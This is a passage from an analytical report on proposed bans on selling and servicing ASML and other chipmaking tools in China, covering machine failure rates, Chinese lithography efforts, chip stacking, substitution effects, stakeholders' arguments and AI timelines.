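| Machines that break down each year | Working after three years without repairs | Working after three years with stripped parts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61 | 89 |
| 60% | 6 | 61 |

Stripping some machines for parts to repair others would therefore help a great deal if the machines broke down for different reasons, but much less if they all needed the same part, such as the laser.

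Machines can also keep running but become less accurate. In the earlier example of a chip that needs 30 exposures, 55% of the dies survive if each exposure ruins 2% of them. If poor calibration raises the loss to 3%, only 40% survive, and the factory would lose more than a quarter of its output.

#### How many machines a ban would affect

Published counts differ partly because they cover different types of machines. ASML's China president put the number of the company's lithography and measuring machines in the country at nearly 1,400 in 2023. The estimate of about 350 covers only immersion machines.

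Sales figures make a total of 350 immersion machines plausible. McGuire reports that China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Adding the roughly 146 it bought in 2023 and 2024 brings the total to about 180. If China bought about 80 a year in 2025 and 2026, which would fit its spending, it would have around 340, plus any machines bought before 2021.

The number of factories affected depends on the ban. In 2024, ASML's departing chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected limits on servicing some high-end machines to affect only a few Chinese factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. TNW reports that the version of the MATCH Act that went through committee in April would have affected every advanced and nearly advanced factory in China. The final bill may let officials license repairs, which could keep the machines running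 for as long as the licences continued.

#### Taking machines apart to copy them

Some critics worry that Chinese engineers would dismantle abandoned machines and copy them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* describes copies of ASML's immersion machines as a more immediate concern than Chinese EUV machines.

A ban would mean China lost less by taking a machine apart to copy it, because a machine that no longer works has no other use. It would also remove ASML's engineers, who might notice if a customer dismantled one. But China owns hundreds of these machines and could have taken one apart years ago. Dismantling a lens shows its shape and material, but not how Zeiss makes it so precisely. Copying is probably more of a risk for lasers, stages and other spare parts, because Chinese suppliers would suddenly have hundreds of customers who urgently needed them.

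### Chinese lithography machines

China has at least two immersion lithography projects. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) announced in 2023 that it had built a machine for 28-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. SMIC is testing another 28-nanometre machine from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei, and the developers hope to make 7-nanometre chips with it through repeated exposures.

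TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the Swiss bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make advanced lithography machines until after 2030. McGuire, who is more pessimistic about China's chances, wrote in 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation from 2004.

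These views can be partly reconciled, because a company can build a working machine years before a factory can rely on it for thousands of wafers a day. Chinese companies seem likely to build immersion machines in the early 2030s, and may build useful ones before 2030.

China is much further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China was 10 to 15 years behind, though he has an interest in telling investors that the company is hard to catch. UBS also doesn't expect China to match ASML's best machine this decade. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. Its builders included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines, so copying evidently helped them.

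#### The suspected EUV machine

In June 2026 it emerged that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML executives that one of the company's own EUV machines might be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The account came from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (Chen, 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine to China and called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

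The suspicion is unproven, and there is good reason to doubt it because an EUV machine is very hard to smuggle. McGuire notes that moving one takes three Boeing 747s. If China did have one, it would probably be more valuable as a model to study than for making chips, because the machine would need parts that only ASML and its suppliers make.

#### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei also plans to depend less on lithography by stacking two layers of logic in a chip, which would fit more transistors into the same area even if SMIC can't make them smaller. Huawei reports that its first phone chip of this kind, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor.

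Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same rate of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If the factory joined pairs of these larger dies without testing them first, about 1% of the stacks would work. Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia.

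Current export controls don't cover most of the tools that join the layers. A ban on lithography machines alone wouldn't close off this route, but the MATCH Act could make it harder by banning nearly all foreign equipment for SMIC and other covered factories.

### Do bans speed up substitution?

Critics of export controls often argue that the controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. ASML's Wennink said in 2023 that pressure would make China redouble its efforts. YMTC's turn to Chinese tools and Naura's rapid growth support this argument.

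AI software shows the same pattern. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. But on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released software that helps its models run on Huawei's chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

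This evidence doesn't show how much the controls sped up substitution. China has had an official policy of replacing foreign chip technology since well before 2022, and Chinese toolmakers were already gaining customers. McGuire reports that their share of the domestic market more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14%. A ban can also slow substitution if it stops foreign parts from reaching Chinese toolmakers, as the MATCH Act would.

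The effect of a full cut-off would probably depend mostly on the kind of machine. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough for many jobs, so a ban on foreign ones would mainly bring Chinese toolmakers more orders and experience. Lithography machines would be harder to replace, because they rely on decades of work on optics that money and determination can't quickly make up for.

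Extending the immersion ban to the whole country would give SMEE and Yuliangsheng a large new market. TNW puts the price of an ASML immersion machine at close to $90 million, so the 90 that China bought in 2024 would have cost about $8.1 billion. Many went to factories that claimed to make older chips, where a crude Chinese machine is more likely to be useful. Supplying these factories could give a Chinese toolmaker the practice it needs before it tries to supply advanced ones.

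### The best arguments on each side

McGuire sees chipmaking tools as the strongest leverage the United States has over Chinese technology. Every advanced chip requires them, and they are among the hardest machines to copy. He points out that Chinese logic chips were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three in 2025. He wants a ban on every tool that can process the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips. Such a ban would go well beyond the MATCH Act and disrupt much of China's production of ordinary chips.

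The bill's sponsors also say that a ban works only if the allies take part. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, quotes Representative Jefferson Shreve warning that differences with allies create openings for China. Applied Materials and Lam Research would benefit commercially if Tokyo Electron faced the same restrictions.

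Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay against selling China chips or chipmaking tools, because he considers them the main bottleneck for powerful AI. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, so the restrictions would also help its business. Kaplan's training figures weaken Amodei's argument for any single model but strengthen it for research and for running many AI agents.

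The best argument ASML and the Dutch government have against a full cut-off is that partial controls preserve some influence. Chinese factories that still depend on ASML have a reason to follow its conditions, and the government can tighten the rules later. With a full cut-off, it would lose the threat of tighter rules. ASML also has billions of euros in annual sales to protect.

The Dutch also have a precedent for resisting American pressure. ChinaTalk recalls that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. The United States has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline's builders, but Dutch opposition would still make a cut-off harder to enforce.

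Nvidia has argued mainly against chip controls, which reduce its sales. In 2025 Jensen Huang described China as "right behind us", a claim that Huawei's output doesn't support. Nvidia's better argument is that Chinese developers who can't buy its chips will improve Huawei's software instead, as DeepSeek is doing. But this doesn't justify selling China chipmaking tools. A tool ban would restrict Huawei, one of Nvidia's main rivals, so Nvidia's commercial interest in a ban differs from ASML's.

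### How soon advanced AI matters

A ban on selling new chipmaking machines to China would affect its AI only after a long delay. Suppose sales stop in August 2027, about when the MATCH Act's first deadline might expire. A machine due to arrive that month might have taken a year to install and test. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, and Cottier and Bye allow another four months before the chip is in use. The ban would therefore start to reduce the number of AI chips China has in use in about May 2029, or later if China had stockpiled machines beforehand.

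A ban on servicing could work sooner. If machines began to fail or lose accuracy within a few months, China would have fewer new chips in use from about mid-2028.

Some researchers think the most important period could come before either date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the recent acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. If that happens, a tool ban would come too late to matter, and controls on finished chips and rented computing power would be far more important because they affect what China can use now. A quarrel with the Dutch and Japanese in 2027 could even be harmful if it disrupted TSMC's supply of machines.

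A cut-off is most likely to work if the decisive years are roughly 2029 to 2032. By then the loss of new machines would have hurt China's logic and memory factories, and Chinese-made immersion machines would probably still be scarce or unreliable. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 shows how much computing power could be at stake.

The case for a full cut-off is weaker if advanced AI matters most in the late 2030s. Fouquet estimates that China will have its own EUV machines between 2034 and 2039, and a cut-off might bring that date forward by giving Chinese toolmakers more customers. ASML and Tokyo Electron would have lost most of their Chinese sales by then, and their governments would have little left to withhold.
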